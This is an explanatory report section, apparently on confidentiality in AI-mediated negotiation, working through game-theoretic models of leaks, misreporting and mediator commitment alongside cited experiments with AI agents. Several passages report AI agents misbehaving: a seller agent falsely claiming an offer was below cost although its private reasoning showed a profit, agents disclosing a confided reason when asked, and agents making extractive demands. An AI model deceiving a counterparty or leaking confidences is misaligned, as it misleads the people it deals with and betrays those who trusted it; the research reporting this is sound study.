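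A second audience can also keep a speaker from being honest, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. They suggest that a recommendation letter may be less honest if its subject will read it, and that heads of state might only posture if their every remark were public. In their model, a speaker who would be honest with each listener separately is always honest with both together. But McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found that this no longer holds when the speaker can be one of three types instead of two. A party might then be honest with each listener in private but have no credible way of speaking to both at once.

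Farrell and Gibbons also mention a case in which firms seem to have paid more tax to impress a second audience, their investors. When prices are rising, a firm can lower its reported profits, and so its tax, by assuming that it sells its newest and most expensive stock first. Many American firms were slow to adopt this method in the inflationary 1970s, which puzzled economists. Investors read the same accounts as the tax authority, and the firms may have preferred to look profitable. This explanation is only a suggestion, and the case isn't pure cheap talk, because the tax bill depended directly on the reported profits.

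A party may prefer silence even if both listeners would believe what it said. In another of their examples, a boss knows which of two employees will be promoted and wants to keep both. Each would stay if they thought they had an even chance of promotion, but the one passed over would leave if the boss told them the truth. The boss therefore reveals nothing. A company in a similar position may not answer a mediator's simple question, even if it trusts the mediator completely.

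### Distortions that a mediator can undo

If everyone bids 80% of their value, the bidder with the highest value still bids the most, so the auctioneer can pick the right winner without correcting the bids. The auctioneer can also recover each value by dividing the bid by 0.8. But outsiders who know the rule can do the same, so a distortion that the mediator can undo gives little protection against a well-informed listener.

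The problem is worse when one party has more to fear from a leak than another. Suppose two bidders have values anywhere from 0 to 100. After a leak, outsiders would take the whole gap between A's bid and the price from A, who must negotiate with unions afterwards, and nothing from B. B bids honestly and A bids half its value. If A's value is 100 and B's is 60, B wins with a bid of 60 against 50. The item goes to the wrong bidder a quarter of the time. An auctioneer who knew which bidder was exposed could try to allow for this, but one who didn't know couldn't tell whether a bid of 50 came from a bidder with a value of 50 or 100.

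Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, analyze this kind of confusion. The people in their model differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them by it, and in their gaming ability, which determines how easily they can exaggerate. As the stakes rise, their behaviour reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. Frankel and Kartik also found that showing people's actions to additional observers can make those actions less informative for the existing observers. A leak makes parties' reports less informative for a mediator in this way when it brings in a listener who rewards exaggeration.

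A simple equation in the same spirit shows what a mediator loses. Let a seller with true cost η report

x = η + λγ,

where λ is the leak probability and γ measures how much a leak would hurt this seller. If γ is 20 for everyone and λ is one in four, each seller adds 5 to its cost, and the mediator can subtract 5 and recover the truth exactly. Now suppose that γ varies between sellers, with a standard deviation of 20, that true costs have a standard deviation of 10, and that the two are unrelated. At the same λ, true costs account for 80% of the variation in reports. At a λ of one half they account for 50%, and when a leak is certain, for only 20%. By then a high report is mostly a sign that the seller is afraid of a leak. What matters is how much the sellers' exaggerations differ, since even a very large exaggeration is harmless to the mediator if everyone makes the same one.

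The mediator can't correct for other distortions, even if all parties have the same fears. Under the fixed price of 80, every buyer with a ceiling above 81 has reason to report 81 if it expects a leak. If they all do so, the mediator can't tell a buyer with a ceiling of 85 from one with a ceiling of 100. Correction is also impossible when every weak party claims strength or every inventor stays silent.

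A mediator that corrects reports must also consider how the parties will respond to the correction. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who exaggerate more when a decision depends more on their reports. In its main numerical example, what people would report honestly and their ability to exaggerate vary equally and are unrelated. A decision-maker who gives reports full weight then makes errors as large as one who ignores them, even after subtracting the average exaggeration. A decision-maker who keeps adjusting the weight to the latest data settles at 0.68, which makes the average squared error 68% lower than ignoring the reports would. The best weight to commit to is 0.59, which lowers the error by 71% because people then exaggerate less.

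The decision-maker will find this commitment hard to keep. Once people are responding to a weight of 0.59, their reports are accurate enough to justify a weight of 0.74, and if they expect the decision-maker to raise the weight, they will exaggerate again. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) examines an intermediary that turns a person's data into a score for someone else to act on. It finds that a less detailed score can help the recipient predict better, because having less detail limits how far the recipient can depart from such a commitment.

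If the mediator gives reports less weight, parties have less reason to try to influence its proposal by exaggerating. This doesn't protect a party who fears that someone will read the transcript of its private chat, because the transcript still contains the figure the party reported.

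## Which deals does the mediator miss when reports are distorted?

A distorted report can cost the parties a sale if price is the only issue. If they have several issues to settle, they may still reach a deal but miss a much better one. In 1925 the management theorist Mary Parker Follett told of two sisters who wanted the same orange and cut it in half, although one needed only the peel and the other only the juice. Chang, Hwang and Krasa (2024), in *Integrative Negotiation*, retell her story to argue that economists have mostly studied how bargainers divide a gain and neglected how they find one.

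A mediator creates value mainly by finding trades like the one the sisters missed. Changing the price only moves money from one side to the other, but giving each side the issue it cares about more increases the total value. To propose such a trade, the mediator has to know each side's priorities. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, a buyer and a seller of a basketball jersey argued over a refund, two hostile reviews and apologies. Each side divided 100 points among these issues, and the mediator could see the points. AI mediators suggested a trade-off at 38% of their opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for novice human mediators. When the two sides' priorities differed a lot, joint gains also appeared to be higher with the AI, though this result was only marginally significant.

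That experiment shows what a mediator can do once it has the parties' priorities, but it doesn't test whether the parties would disclose their real ones. A human seller's bonus depended on the points the seller had stated, so the seller had no separate, private priorities to protect.

*Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) describes mediators that ask each side a series of questions, instead of asking for everything at once, and stop when they find a deal that can't be made better for one side without making it worse for another. The answers still have to show which trade-offs each side would accept.

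Parties have good reason to hide their priorities. A landlord who learns that a tenant cares far more about the moving date than the rent can demand a much higher rent in return for that date. Murnighan, Babcock and colleagues (1999), in *The Information Dilemma in Negotiations*, explain that revealing priorities can lead to a more efficient agreement, but the other side can use them against whoever revealed them. In their two experiments, revealing preferences hurt the negotiators who did it. Similarly, *The first-mover disadvantage* (2014) found that making the first offer, which usually helps a negotiator, can backfire if the offer reveals that both sides want the same thing on some issue.

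Thompson (1991), in *Information exchange in negotiation*, found that negotiators who shared information did no worse than their opponents, and that joint gains rose even when only one of the two shared it. Being honest about priorities evidently does not always hurt a negotiator, and whether it does depends on how the other side uses the information.

### An example with two issues

In an example invented for this report, parties A and B have to settle two issues, X and Y, and can split either one. A values X at 80 and Y at 20, while B values X at 20 and Y at 80. Each party can report its true values to the mediator or hide them by claiming to value both issues at 50.

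If at least one party is honest, the mediator gives X to A and Y to B, which is worth 80 to each. One honest report is enough because it shows which issue that party would give up, much as Thompson found. If both hide this, the mediator finds no trade and splits both issues in half, which is worth 50 to each, compared with an outside option of 40.

With probability λ, both reports leak before the parties accept the proposal. If A was honest and B hid, B now knows what A cares about and demands all of Y and half of X. That leaves A with 40, no better than its outside option, and gives B 90. A can't do the same to B, because B claimed only to value both issues equally. If both were honest, neither has an advantage, and the example assumes they keep the original deal. If both hid, neither learns anything it can use.

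A party can therefore expect the following.

| | The other side is honest | The other side hides |
|---|---|---|
| Being honest | 80 | 80 − 40λ |
| Hiding | 80 + 10λ | 50 |

Against an honest opponent, hiding gains 10λ. Against an opponent who hides, honesty gains 30 − 40λ, because somebody has to reveal the trade. If both parties behave alike, each must be honest just often enough to leave the other indifferent. Writing h for the probability of honesty, this requires

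10λh = (30 − 40λ)(1 − h), so h = (3 − 4λ) / (3 − 3λ).

The parties' joint value is then 160 − 80λ² / (3 − 3λ).

| Leak probability λ | Chance that each party is honest | Joint value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 160 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 160 |
| 0.3 | 86% | 157 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 147 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 136 |
| 0.75 or more | 0% | 100 |

A low leak rate λ reduces joint value very little here, because the loss grows with the square of λ. When only one party hides, it does no harm unless a leak follows, and both parties rarely hide at once when λ is small. At a λ of 0.2, the highest leak rate that Wang and Jiang measured for an AI coordinator, joint value would fall by less than 1%. At 0.6, both parties hide a quarter of the time, and the mediator then misses the trade.

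For any λ above 0 and below 0.75, there are also two lopsided equilibria, in which one side always reveals and the other always hides. The hider does better than it would by being honest, and the revealer gets 80 − 40λ, which is more than the 50 it would get if both hid. At a λ of 0.3, the revealer expects 68 and the hider 83, for a total of 151, compared with 157 in the table. Above a λ of about 0.53, the lopsided equilibria produce the higher total because the mediator always finds the trade. At 0.6 the total is 142 instead of 136, though the revealer gets only 56.

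A small supplier and its largest customer might settle into such a pattern. The customer would still have reason to worry about leaks. It gets about 87 by hiding when λ is just below 0.75, but 50 when λ is just above, because the supplier stops revealing. Chang and colleagues found a similar effect of bargaining power in a model where neither side has secrets and both have to invest in looking for a better deal. A party that can claim too much of the gain discourages the other from helping to find it, and can end up worse off than a weaker party would.

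### A real procedure with the same weakness

The lopsided pattern also appears in Adjusted Winner, Brams and Taylor's procedure for dividing goods, for example in a divorce. A mediator asks each side to divide 100 points among the items and gives each item to whoever put more points on it. If one side then has more points in total, the mediator transfers part of its winnings to the other side until the totals are equal. If both sides report honestly in the example, A gets X and B gets Y.

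But suppose B learns A's report of 80 and 20 before making its own. B can then report 79 for X and 21 for Y. It still wins Y, but its reported total is only 21 points to A's 80, so the mediator also gives it 37% of X. B ends up with about 87 and A with about 50, fairly close to the 90 and 40 that follow a leak in the invented example.

Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015) proved in *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* that the procedure always has a near-equilibrium in which one side reports truthfully and the other submits a slightly altered copy of the truthful side's report. Neither side could gain more than a tiny amount by changing its report. The procedure limits the damage from misreporting because an honest party always receives at least half of what it thinks everything is worth. Aziz and colleagues also showed that, with a suitable rule for breaking ties, exact equilibria exist and preserve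 at least three-quarters of the joint value that honest reports would produce.

### When the proposal gives the priorities away

In the example so far, the parties learn nothing from the proposal, which makes sense only if they don't know the mediator's rule. Suppose B knows the rule and has claimed to value both issues equally. If the mediator proposes giving X to A and Y to B, B can infer that A was honest, because otherwise the mediator would have split both issues. Inferential disclosure alone then gives B all the information it needs to demand half of X as well.

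An honest party can't learn the other side's report this way, because it sees the same proposal whatever the other side reported. Hiding therefore also lets a party infer the other's report. A party that hides now gets 90 against an honest opponent, and an honest party gets 40 against an opponent who hides. Each does better by hiding whatever the other does, so both hide and get 50 each, when they could have had 80 each if both had been honest. This prisoner's dilemma arises even if the mediator's files are perfectly secure.

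*An Improved Two-Party Negotiation Over Continues Issues Method Secure Against Manipulatory Behavior* (2012) identifies the same difficulty in an established method for helping two parties find joint gains. The method conveys each side's preferences to the other, and the parties' choice of whether to manipulate it can resemble a prisoner's dilemma. So the small loss from a small λ in the earlier table is reassuring only if the proposal doesn't itself reveal who was honest.

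### What AI traders did with each other's values

The example assumes that the mediator needs accurate priorities and that the other side would misuse them. Erdogan and colleagues tested both assumptions by varying what AI agents knew while keeping the goods and the rules the same.

In the trading game, two agents running on the same model exchanged units of two resources. Each could see how many units the other had, and each had mostly what the other valued more. They had up to eight messages to reach a deal. The researchers ran 90 markets for each model at each of three levels of information. At the lowest level, an agent knew only its own values. At the middle level, it also knew which resource the other preferred, and at the highest, it knew the other's exact values. The researchers supplied this information truthfully, so the experiment measures how agents use it, not whether they would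 report honestly.

In one market, the joint gain rose and then fell as two Claude Sonnet 5 agents knew more about each other's values. When each knew only its own values, they swapped one unit for one and achieved half of the largest possible joint gain. When they knew each other's rankings, they swapped two for two and achieved all of it. When they knew each other's exact values, one agent got two units for one, which was better for that agent but reduced the joint gain to 75% of the maximum.

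Over all 90 markets, the effect of moving from rankings to exact values differed by model.

| Model | Joint gain with rankings | Joint gain with exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also did worse with exact values, while Grok 4.3 did better. In this table, the two that did worse had been close to the maximum with rankings alone. There was little left to discover, so exact values were mainly useful for claiming a larger share.

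Erdogan and colleagues counted "extractive" counteroffers, which raise the proposer's gain but reduce the joint gain compared with the previous offer. In markets where the second agent had more room to make such demands, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each averaged 0.63 extractive counteroffers per negotiation with rankings. With exact values, GPT-6 Sol averaged 1.50 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.13. For GPT-6 Sol, the second agent's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum joint gain, while the first agent's fell by 22.5.

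However, extractive offers didn't always reduce the total. GPT-6 Luna made more of them with exact values and still achieved higher joint gains. Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 found trades that were better for both agents in every type of market.

These results also cast doubt on the two-issue example's assumption that two honest parties still get 80 each when their reports leak. Both agents had exact values in this condition, as two honest parties would after a leak, yet some pairs still lost value by fighting over shares. If each honest party lost a tenth of its 80 after a leak, the chance that each is honest at a λ of 0.3 would fall from 86% to 77%, and joint value would fall from 157 to 151.

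More complex trades reverse the effect. With ten resources to exchange, exact values produced higher joint gains than rankings for nine of the ten models, and GPT-6 Sol's result hardly changed. GPT-5.1's joint gain rose from 63.8% of the maximum with rankings to 80.4% with exact values. With six resources, swapping everything each side had plenty of gave the maximum joint gain, but with ten it achieved only 43% to 72% of the maximum. A leak between the parties can help them find a good deal when it is this hard to find.

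The AI mediator that came close to the maximum joint gain with complete information worked in a subset of these two-resource markets. When agents running on the same four models negotiated directly in those markets, all four did better with rankings than with exact values. Exact values were therefore most useful when the mediator had them, and did harm when the parties did. But Erdogan and colleagues ran this comparison only in markets where one agent had more room to extract, and those markets favour keeping the values from the parties.

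### Does the other side always exploit what it learns?

Some AI negotiators seem unable to exploit a leak. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate a car purchase with ten terms, such as price, delivery date and warranty. They gave one side, both or neither a ranked list of the other's priorities. When only the seller had a list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither side had one. The seller recognised what the buyer wanted but tended to concede it without getting enough in return.

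When both sides had the lists, their combined score rose from 1.096 to 1.148, on a scale where each side's ideal outcome counts as 1. A party facing such an opponent would have little reason to hide its priorities. The main experiments used Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025. The lists contained no exact values, so the results are compatible with those of Erdogan and colleagues, whose strongest traders did well with rankings and became more extractive when they had exact figures.

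The benefit of knowing the other side's limits also depends on whether a party can still make an offer. Erdogan and colleagues had agents haggle over a single price with only one offer allowed. A seller that alone knew both sides' limits gained from this knowledge with all ten models when it made the offer. When the buyer made the offer, the seller gained nothing from knowing more with nine of the ten. The hider in the two-issue example can use what it learns only because it can still make a new demand.

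Exact knowledge can also lead both sides to demand so much that no trade happens. In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, a pair could trade only if the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's asking price. Knowing everybody's exact values and costs, instead of only their order, reduced Claude Opus 5.5's joint gain from 94.6% to 64.1% of the maximum and Grok 4.7's from 97.4% to 62.1%. Sellers set prices further above their costs, and most models' buyers bid further below their values. All ten models except Gemini 3.7 Flash did worse.

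### Losses that nobody notices

Some missed deals are obvious. In one negotiation that Erdogan and colleagues reproduce, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 rejected an offer of 25, saying it was below cost, even though the seller had noted in its private reasoning that 25 would bring a profit of 2.6. The buyer, a GPT-5.1 agent that would pay up to 26.6, concluded that the seller's cost was probably above 25. The seller also rejected the buyer's last offer of 26, so they lost a trade worth 4.2 in total. *On Creating and Claiming Value in Negotiations* (Bac, 2001) presents a model in which misleading offers of this general kind can cause an impasse in the early rounds.

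A leak in the dispute game likewise shows up as failed talks, but a deal that misses trades across issues can look like a success. In the example, two parties who both hid their priorities get an even split worth 50 to each, well above their outside options. Nothing in the deal or the mediator's records would show them that they could have had 80 each. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), pairs of AI agents reached agreement in 96.2% of 160 negotiations. All but 0.7% of those agreements could have been improved for one side without making the other worse off. The average deal lost 20.5% of the available joint value, a loss that a mediator would miss if it only counted settlements.

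The size of the loss depends on more than withholding. *Behavioral Disclosure in LLM-Mediated Bilateral Trade* (2026) reports that nine of ten models refused to disclose their price limits in 60% to 98% of trials. But when models bargained over several rounds, efficiency ranged from 92% for Gemini 3 Flash to zero for Claude Opus 4.7, which completed no trades in 60 attempts. Some agents can evidently find a price through offers and counteroffers without stating their limits. This is harder when the parties must find a trade across several issues, because each offer combines many terms and the other side can't easily tell which ones mattered.

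### How distortion limits the leak

When parties hide their priorities, the mediator makes worse proposals, but those proposals and any leaked reports also reveal less. In the two-issue example, a party exposes its true values only if it reports honestly (probability h) and its report leaks (probability λ). The probability of exposure, λh, is 26% at a λ of 0.3 and peaks at one in three at 0.5. It then falls to 30% at 0.6 and to zero at 0.75, where three in four reports leak but all of them claim 50/50. The mediator could subtract an exaggeration of known size, but it can't recover a party's priorities from a 50/50 claim.

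Counting exposed secrets is therefore a poor way to judge a mediator. At a λ of 0.75, an auditor would find that neither party had learned the other's true priorities, because neither had confided them to the mediator. If better security cut λ to 0.5, exposure would rise from zero to one in three. But each party's expected payoff would also rise, from 50 to 73, because at least one of them would now usually reveal the trade.

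Cummings, Ligett and colleagues (2015), in *The Strange Case of Privacy in Equilibrium Models*, found a similar reversal in advertising. In their model, a consumer decides whether to buy something, and an advertiser receives a noisy signal of that decision before choosing which of two credit cards to advertise. The consumer wants to see the card with the lower interest rate, and the advertiser would rather show it to the kind of person who tends to buy. Some consumers may therefore buy partly to get the better advertisement. Adding noise weakens that motive, so purchases reflect it less, and the signal can then carry more information about what kind of person the consumer is.

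In their model, better privacy can lower the consumer's welfare and raise the advertiser's profit, and a small change in the noise can make either quantity jump. In the two-issue example, by contrast, better secrecy always helps both parties as long as they behave alike, because their honesty also creates the gain they share.

Distorted reports also hurt a mediator that aims to learn what the parties want. Elzayn and Schutzman (2019), in *Price of Privacy in the Keynesian Beauty Contest*, analyse people who try to guess an unknown quantity and match each other's guesses, but who lose something if an observer can work out their private information. They protect themselves by adding random noise to their actions, which makes it harder for them to coordinate and gives anyone who combines their actions a less precise estimate of the quantity. Both losses are large when people care strongly about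 privacy and small when their information was poor to begin with. By the same reasoning, a mediator would lose the most information from parties who know exactly what they want and are most afraid of revealing it.

The protection from this feedback depends on how likely a leak already is. If everyone stayed honest at a λ of 0.3, a party's true values would reach the other side 30% of the time, and hiding reduces this only to 26%. At the leak rates that Wang and Jiang measured, each party in the example would still be honest more than 90% of the time, so almost every leaked report would be true.

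## What if the parties cannot verify that the mediator keeps secrets?

The calculations so far assumed that both parties know the leak probability λ. In practice, a party sees little more than a promise of confidentiality and then a proposal. If the parties expect a λ of 0.2, a mediator that never leaks gets no benefit from its discretion.

The revelation principle assumes that the mediator uses reports only as it announced, so it does not cover this case. A party has less reason to tell the whole truth if the mediator, or anyone who can read its files, might later use the report in some other way.

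### An employer who learns too much

*Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and Noisy Communication* (Bester and Strausz, 2003) gives an example of what goes wrong when the listener is free to act on what it hears. A worker is ordinary or skilled with equal probability, and only the worker knows which. Working at pace y costs an ordinary worker y²/5 and a skilled one y²/6. The work is worth 10y − y² to the employer if the worker is ordinary and 10y − y²/4 if skilled. The employer can promise a wage for each report but not a pace, which it sets after hearing the report.

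An employer who is sure of the worker's type sets a pace of 5 for an ordinary worker and 20 for a skilled one. For a skilled worker, the effort therefore costs 66.7 after admitting skill and 4.2 after claiming to be ordinary. To get honest reports, the employer has to pay 67.5 after a report of skill and 5 otherwise, which leaves it an average profit of 26.25. It would earn more, 27.2, if it asked nothing, set a pace of 8 for everyone and paid 12.8.

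The employer can do slightly better still if some workers lie. Suppose it pays 20 after a report of skill and 5 otherwise, and ordinary workers claim to be skilled half the time. A worker who claims skill is then skilled with probability 2/3, and the employer's best pace is 10. An ordinary worker is willing to lie or be honest, because lying yields 20 − 100/5 = 0 and honesty yields 5 − 25/5 = 0. The employer earns 27.5. The lies keep the employer unsure and the pace moderate, so a skilled worker will admit to being skilled for 20 instead of 67.5.

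Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, proved a general result of this kind for a single informed party. A designer who can't fully commit can still ask the party for its type, and telling the truth can be one of the party's best choices, but the party may not tell the truth every time. A mediator that can't fully commit should therefore expect some false reports even under its best available rule.

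### A device that garbles the report

If the worker reports to a device that sometimes alters the message, the reports can be honest while the employer remains unsure of the worker's ability. In the best design for this example, the device always passes on a report of skill. It passes on a report of ordinary ability 80% of the time and changes it to "skilled" the other 20%. When the employer receives the message "skilled", they believe there is a 17% chance that the worker is ordinary and set a pace of about 13.

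| What the employer learns | Employer's average profit |
|---|---|
| The worker's true type | 26.25 |
| Nothing | 27.2 |
| A report that ordinary workers falsify half the time | 27.5 |
| The output of the best garbling device | 28.7 |
| The true type, with a binding promise about pace | 40.1 |

Bester and Strausz calculated the profits for falsified reports and for the device. The others follow from the same payoffs.

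The device works better than voluntary lying because a worker who sometimes lies must be indifferent between the two reports, while a worker who uses the device only has to find the gamble acceptable on average. Under the best design, an ordinary worker gains about 1 when the device passes on the truth and loses about 4 when it sends the false message. No ordinary worker would choose to send the false message, but accepting the gamble is no worse for the worker than refusing the job.

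Doval and Skreta (2020), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, extended this approach to dealings that last for many periods, where the designer can commit to today's rules but not to tomorrow's. They proved that any equilibrium outcome can arise from a device to which the party reports truthfully, and whose output is what the designer should now believe about the party. The rules therefore also determine how much the designer learns. In the employer example, the two possible outputs would be "certainly ordinary" and "17% likely to be ordinary". The design must meet the usual truth-telling condition, and the designer's next action must be in its own interest given the belief it has just received.

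The designer in this framework never sees the report itself. It also can't recover the report by later asking the party what it told the device, since Doval and Skreta showed that the designer can't elicit this information in any way that affects payoffs.

### Separating the listener from the negotiator

These results suggest dividing an AI mediator into two parts. One would receive the parties' confidences and output only a price or a coarse signal. The other would present the proposal, answer questions and press the parties to settle, without access to the private chats. The agents that Taraz and colleagues studied often revealed Alice's reason for avoiding Bob when a colleague asked them directly. A negotiating part that had never received the reason could not reveal it, even if Bob pressed hard.

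The division has limits. In the employer example, the device closes only about a tenth of the gap between 27.5 and 40.1, because the employer can still set the pace. Similarly, a seller who sees only the mediator's price can still demand more.

The parties also have to trust the device. Doval and Skreta assume that the designer follows the current period's rules, so their result doesn't cover a company that promises to separate the two components and then reads the chats. Lomys and Yamashita (2022), in *A Mediator Approach to Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, instead give the listening role to a separate mediator, which can commit to any rule because it has no stake in the outcome. Real mediators often do have a stake, such as a fee for each settlement. A mediator paid this way would be tempted to propose an equal split to every pair of strong parties in the dispute game, although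 the best rule leaves half of those pairs without a proposal.

Lomys and Yamashita also found that a planned leak can benefit the side that receives it. In their model, a seller who can't commit to future prices faces a buyer with a high or low valuation. The seller's best arrangement keeps the buyer's report secret until a set date, then reveals it exactly. The seller first offers a high-valuation buyer a discount, then charges the full high valuation until that date. Because the seller knows the report will come out, it has less reason to cut its price while it waits. A buyer who asks only whether its report is secret today may therefore overlook the agreement to reveal it later, which is an important term.

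Documents don't remove the need for commitment either. In *Mediated Disclosure*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) study an informed party that can prove what it knows, and whose preferences don't depend on those facts. If every type of party has a proof that no other type could submit, a mediator can bring about any outcome the listener would accept. But the mediator must publicly commit in advance to how it will blur the proofs. The mediator also holds proof of the party's position, which would do more damage if leaked than an unsupported claim would.

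Most of this theory concerns one informed party, but a mediator usually has two. Evans and Reiche (2008), in *Imperfect commitment and the revelation principle*, note that the 2001 result fails when there are several parties. They show that payments between the parties can restore it, unless at least two of them have private information. This is the usual case in mediation, so a mediator that can't commit may have no simple rule based on type reports that is sure to be the best available.

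### A mediator that remembers

A mediator that keeps a party's report secret from the other side can still use it against that party if the party deals with the mediator again. Economists call the resulting problem the ratchet effect. In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole trace it to centrally planned economies, where planners revised a firm's incentives after seeing how much it produced. A factory that did well one year could expect a harder target the next, so it had reason to limit its output.

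Suppose a buyer needs one machine this year and another next year, and its ceiling, the most it will pay for each, is either 70 or 100. The mediator stores the ceiling the buyer reports this year and proposes it as next year's price. A buyer with a ceiling of 100 then gains nothing next year if it reported honestly, and gains 30 if it reported 70.

Let H and L stand for reports of 100 and 70. After each report, the buyer gets a machine this year with probability x and pays t on average. The buyer with the higher ceiling is honest if

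100x(H) − t(H) ≥ 100x(L) − t(L) + 30.

The buyer with the lower ceiling gains nothing next year whatever it reports, because it would refuse a price of 100. It is honest if

70x(L) − t(L) ≥ 70x(H) − t(H).

Adding the two conditions gives x(L) ≤ x(H) − 1. Both types can therefore be honest only if a buyer that reports 70 never gets a machine this year. If the buyer needed machines in two later years, the 30 would become 60 and no rule could make both types honest. Any discount large enough to compensate the buyer that values a machine at 100 for its later losses would also attract the buyer that values it at 70, which could buy at the discount now and refuse to buy later.

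*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) gives a similarly strong result for a principal that hires the same agent twice under short-term contracts. Whatever scheme the principal offers in the first period, no equilibrium fully reveals the agent's ability, and agents with different abilities often behave alike. *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect* (Gerardi and Maestri) studies a model with potentially unlimited periods. When both sides are very patient and productive workers are rare, the firm offers everyone the same contract.

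A mediator could avoid the ratchet effect by deleting its records after each deal, but only if the parties believe that it does. Even if the mediator deletes its records, the seller may remember the price. If a buyer who reported 100 paid 85 this year, the seller knows that the buyer can pay at least 85 next year.

The opposite approach is to use the first report for every later deal, under terms that nobody can change. Lomys and Yamashita describe such a scheme by Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes, who call it a "smart contract". The buyer's first report determines all the outcomes, and the seller sees only whether a trade happens in each period. The seller does better under this contract than when it sets a new price each time, so both sides can have reason to want the report hidden from the seller.

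### Does hidden discretion earn any trust?

Some mediators are presumably more discreet than others, but if parties cannot tell which, they may trust every mediator less than the average one deserves. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) suggests why. In Li's model, a principal offers a contract, an agent responds, and the principal then honours the contract or breaks it. Only the principal knows how tempted it will be to break the contract. Li concludes that every principal gets the terms that the least trustworthy one would get if everybody knew its type.

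Li's main example is a company that borrows from an investor. Investing an amount i costs the investor i + i²/2 and brings the company 2i. The company owes i plus interest at rate r. If it defaults, a court gives the investor the company's assets instead. When the investor knows the assets are worth at least 0.75, the company offers 50% interest, borrows 0.5 and gains 0.25. When the investor knows they are worth only 0.1, the company can credibly offer only 9.2%, so it borrows 0.092 and gains 0.083. If the assets are secret and some companies have only 0.1, every company gains 0.083, even if 99% of companies have ample assets.

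Everyone would do better under another arrangement. If 80% of companies are rich, for example, all companies could promise 50% and the investor could lend 0.2. Rich companies would then repay and gain 0.1, while poor ones would default and gain 0.3. Li rules this out with the Intuitive Criterion, a standard restriction on beliefs. It requires the investor not to attribute an unexpected offer to a company that would lose by making it, whatever the investor concluded from the offer.

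Suppose a company offers slightly under 20% and the investor believes it is rich. A rich company would borrow almost as much as before at a much lower rate, and gain about 0.16. A poor company would lose a little, because it never pays the interest anyway and would now borrow slightly less. The investor should therefore infer that the company is rich, so rich companies abandon the 50% offer. Poor companies can no longer borrow at 50% without them, so they would imitate any offer that brought rich companies a larger loan. This leaves only terms that even the poorest company would honour.

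The argument applies fairly naturally to mediation. The mediator promises confidentiality, the party decides how much to confide, and the mediator keeps the promise or exploits what it was told. More candour leads to better proposals but also gives the mediator more to sell. Li's main result assumes that breaking the contract only transfers value between the two sides, but an extension covers cases where it destroys value. A leak that costs a buyer 19 and earns the mediator a bribe of 5 would fit the extension, because the model includes only the mediator and the buyer and so leaves out the seller's gain.

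Other conditions fit less well. The argument needs terms that cost the principal something only if it keeps its word, as interest does. A trustworthy company can then set itself apart by offering less interest, which a company planning to default has no reason to do. If every mediator makes the same free promise of confidentiality, a discreet one has no comparable way to set itself apart, and the pooled arrangement need not collapse. Li also assumes that principals know how tempted they will be to break their word, but many of the leaks that researchers have found in AI agents look like mistakes. An operator that doesn't know how often its system leaks can't signal it, and the parties might reasonably judge it by the average.

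In the dispute game, how much it matters whether parties assume the worst about a mediator or respond to the average depends on how common leaky mediators are. Suppose some mediators always leak and the rest never do. If parties treat every mediator as a leaker, the best honest rule keeps the peace 80% of the time. If they respond to the average, it keeps the peace 85.6% of the time when one in twenty mediators leaks and 81.4% when one in five does, so assuming the worst makes little difference in the second case. Under either approach, a mediator that never leaks falls short of the 87.5% it could achieve if the parties knew it never leaked.

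Li's result therefore shows only that hidden discretion can be worthless when mediators know their own temptations and compete on terms that burden only the honest ones. It does not show that parties will treat every unverified mediator as leaky. Nobody seems to have proved a version with a mediator and two informed parties.

Li found that disclosure helps only if it separates some principals from the worst type, and that a company with a credit rating borrows on terms suited to the weakest company in its band. By analogy, if mediators were certified as having a λ below 5%, parties would treat each of them as if its λ were 5%. More careful mediators would gain nothing further unless the certifier added a stricter grade.

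### Can reputation replace proof?

Li's model covers a single deal, but a mediator that wants future clients has more to lose. If it expects to earn 5 on each of its next 1,000 cases, exposure could cost it 5,000. Even a 1% chance of exposure would then mean an expected loss of 50, which is more than a bribe of 19. Li notes that earlier models of repeated relationships reached the opposite conclusion, and suggests that repetition may be one reason.

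A client may never learn of a leak. A buyer who faces a demand for 99 can't tell whether the seller saw its report or guessed well. Suppose sellers take most of the gain from 20% of buyers by guesswork alone, and a corrupt mediator leaks in one case in ten. The leaks would raise that share to 28%, and it would take about 200 cases to detect the change reliably. A single buyer won't see that many, though a busy AI mediator might handle them in a day.

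Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that nobody can permanently maintain a reputation for acting against their own interest when others observe their behaviour only imperfectly. A mediator that would profit from leaking could build a reputation for discretion and benefit from it for a long time, but not permanently.

A mediator that randomizes its proposals is also harder to keep honest through reputation. *Persuasion for the Long Run* (Best and Quigley, 2017) studies an adviser whose only reason to be honest is that future audiences will judge its record. A patient adviser can do as well as one bound by a commitment only if audiences can check its past conduct perfectly and its best rule always gives the same message in the same situation. The best rule in the dispute game randomizes, so a mediator that always proposed an equal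 split to two strong parties could claim that the proposals came up by chance.

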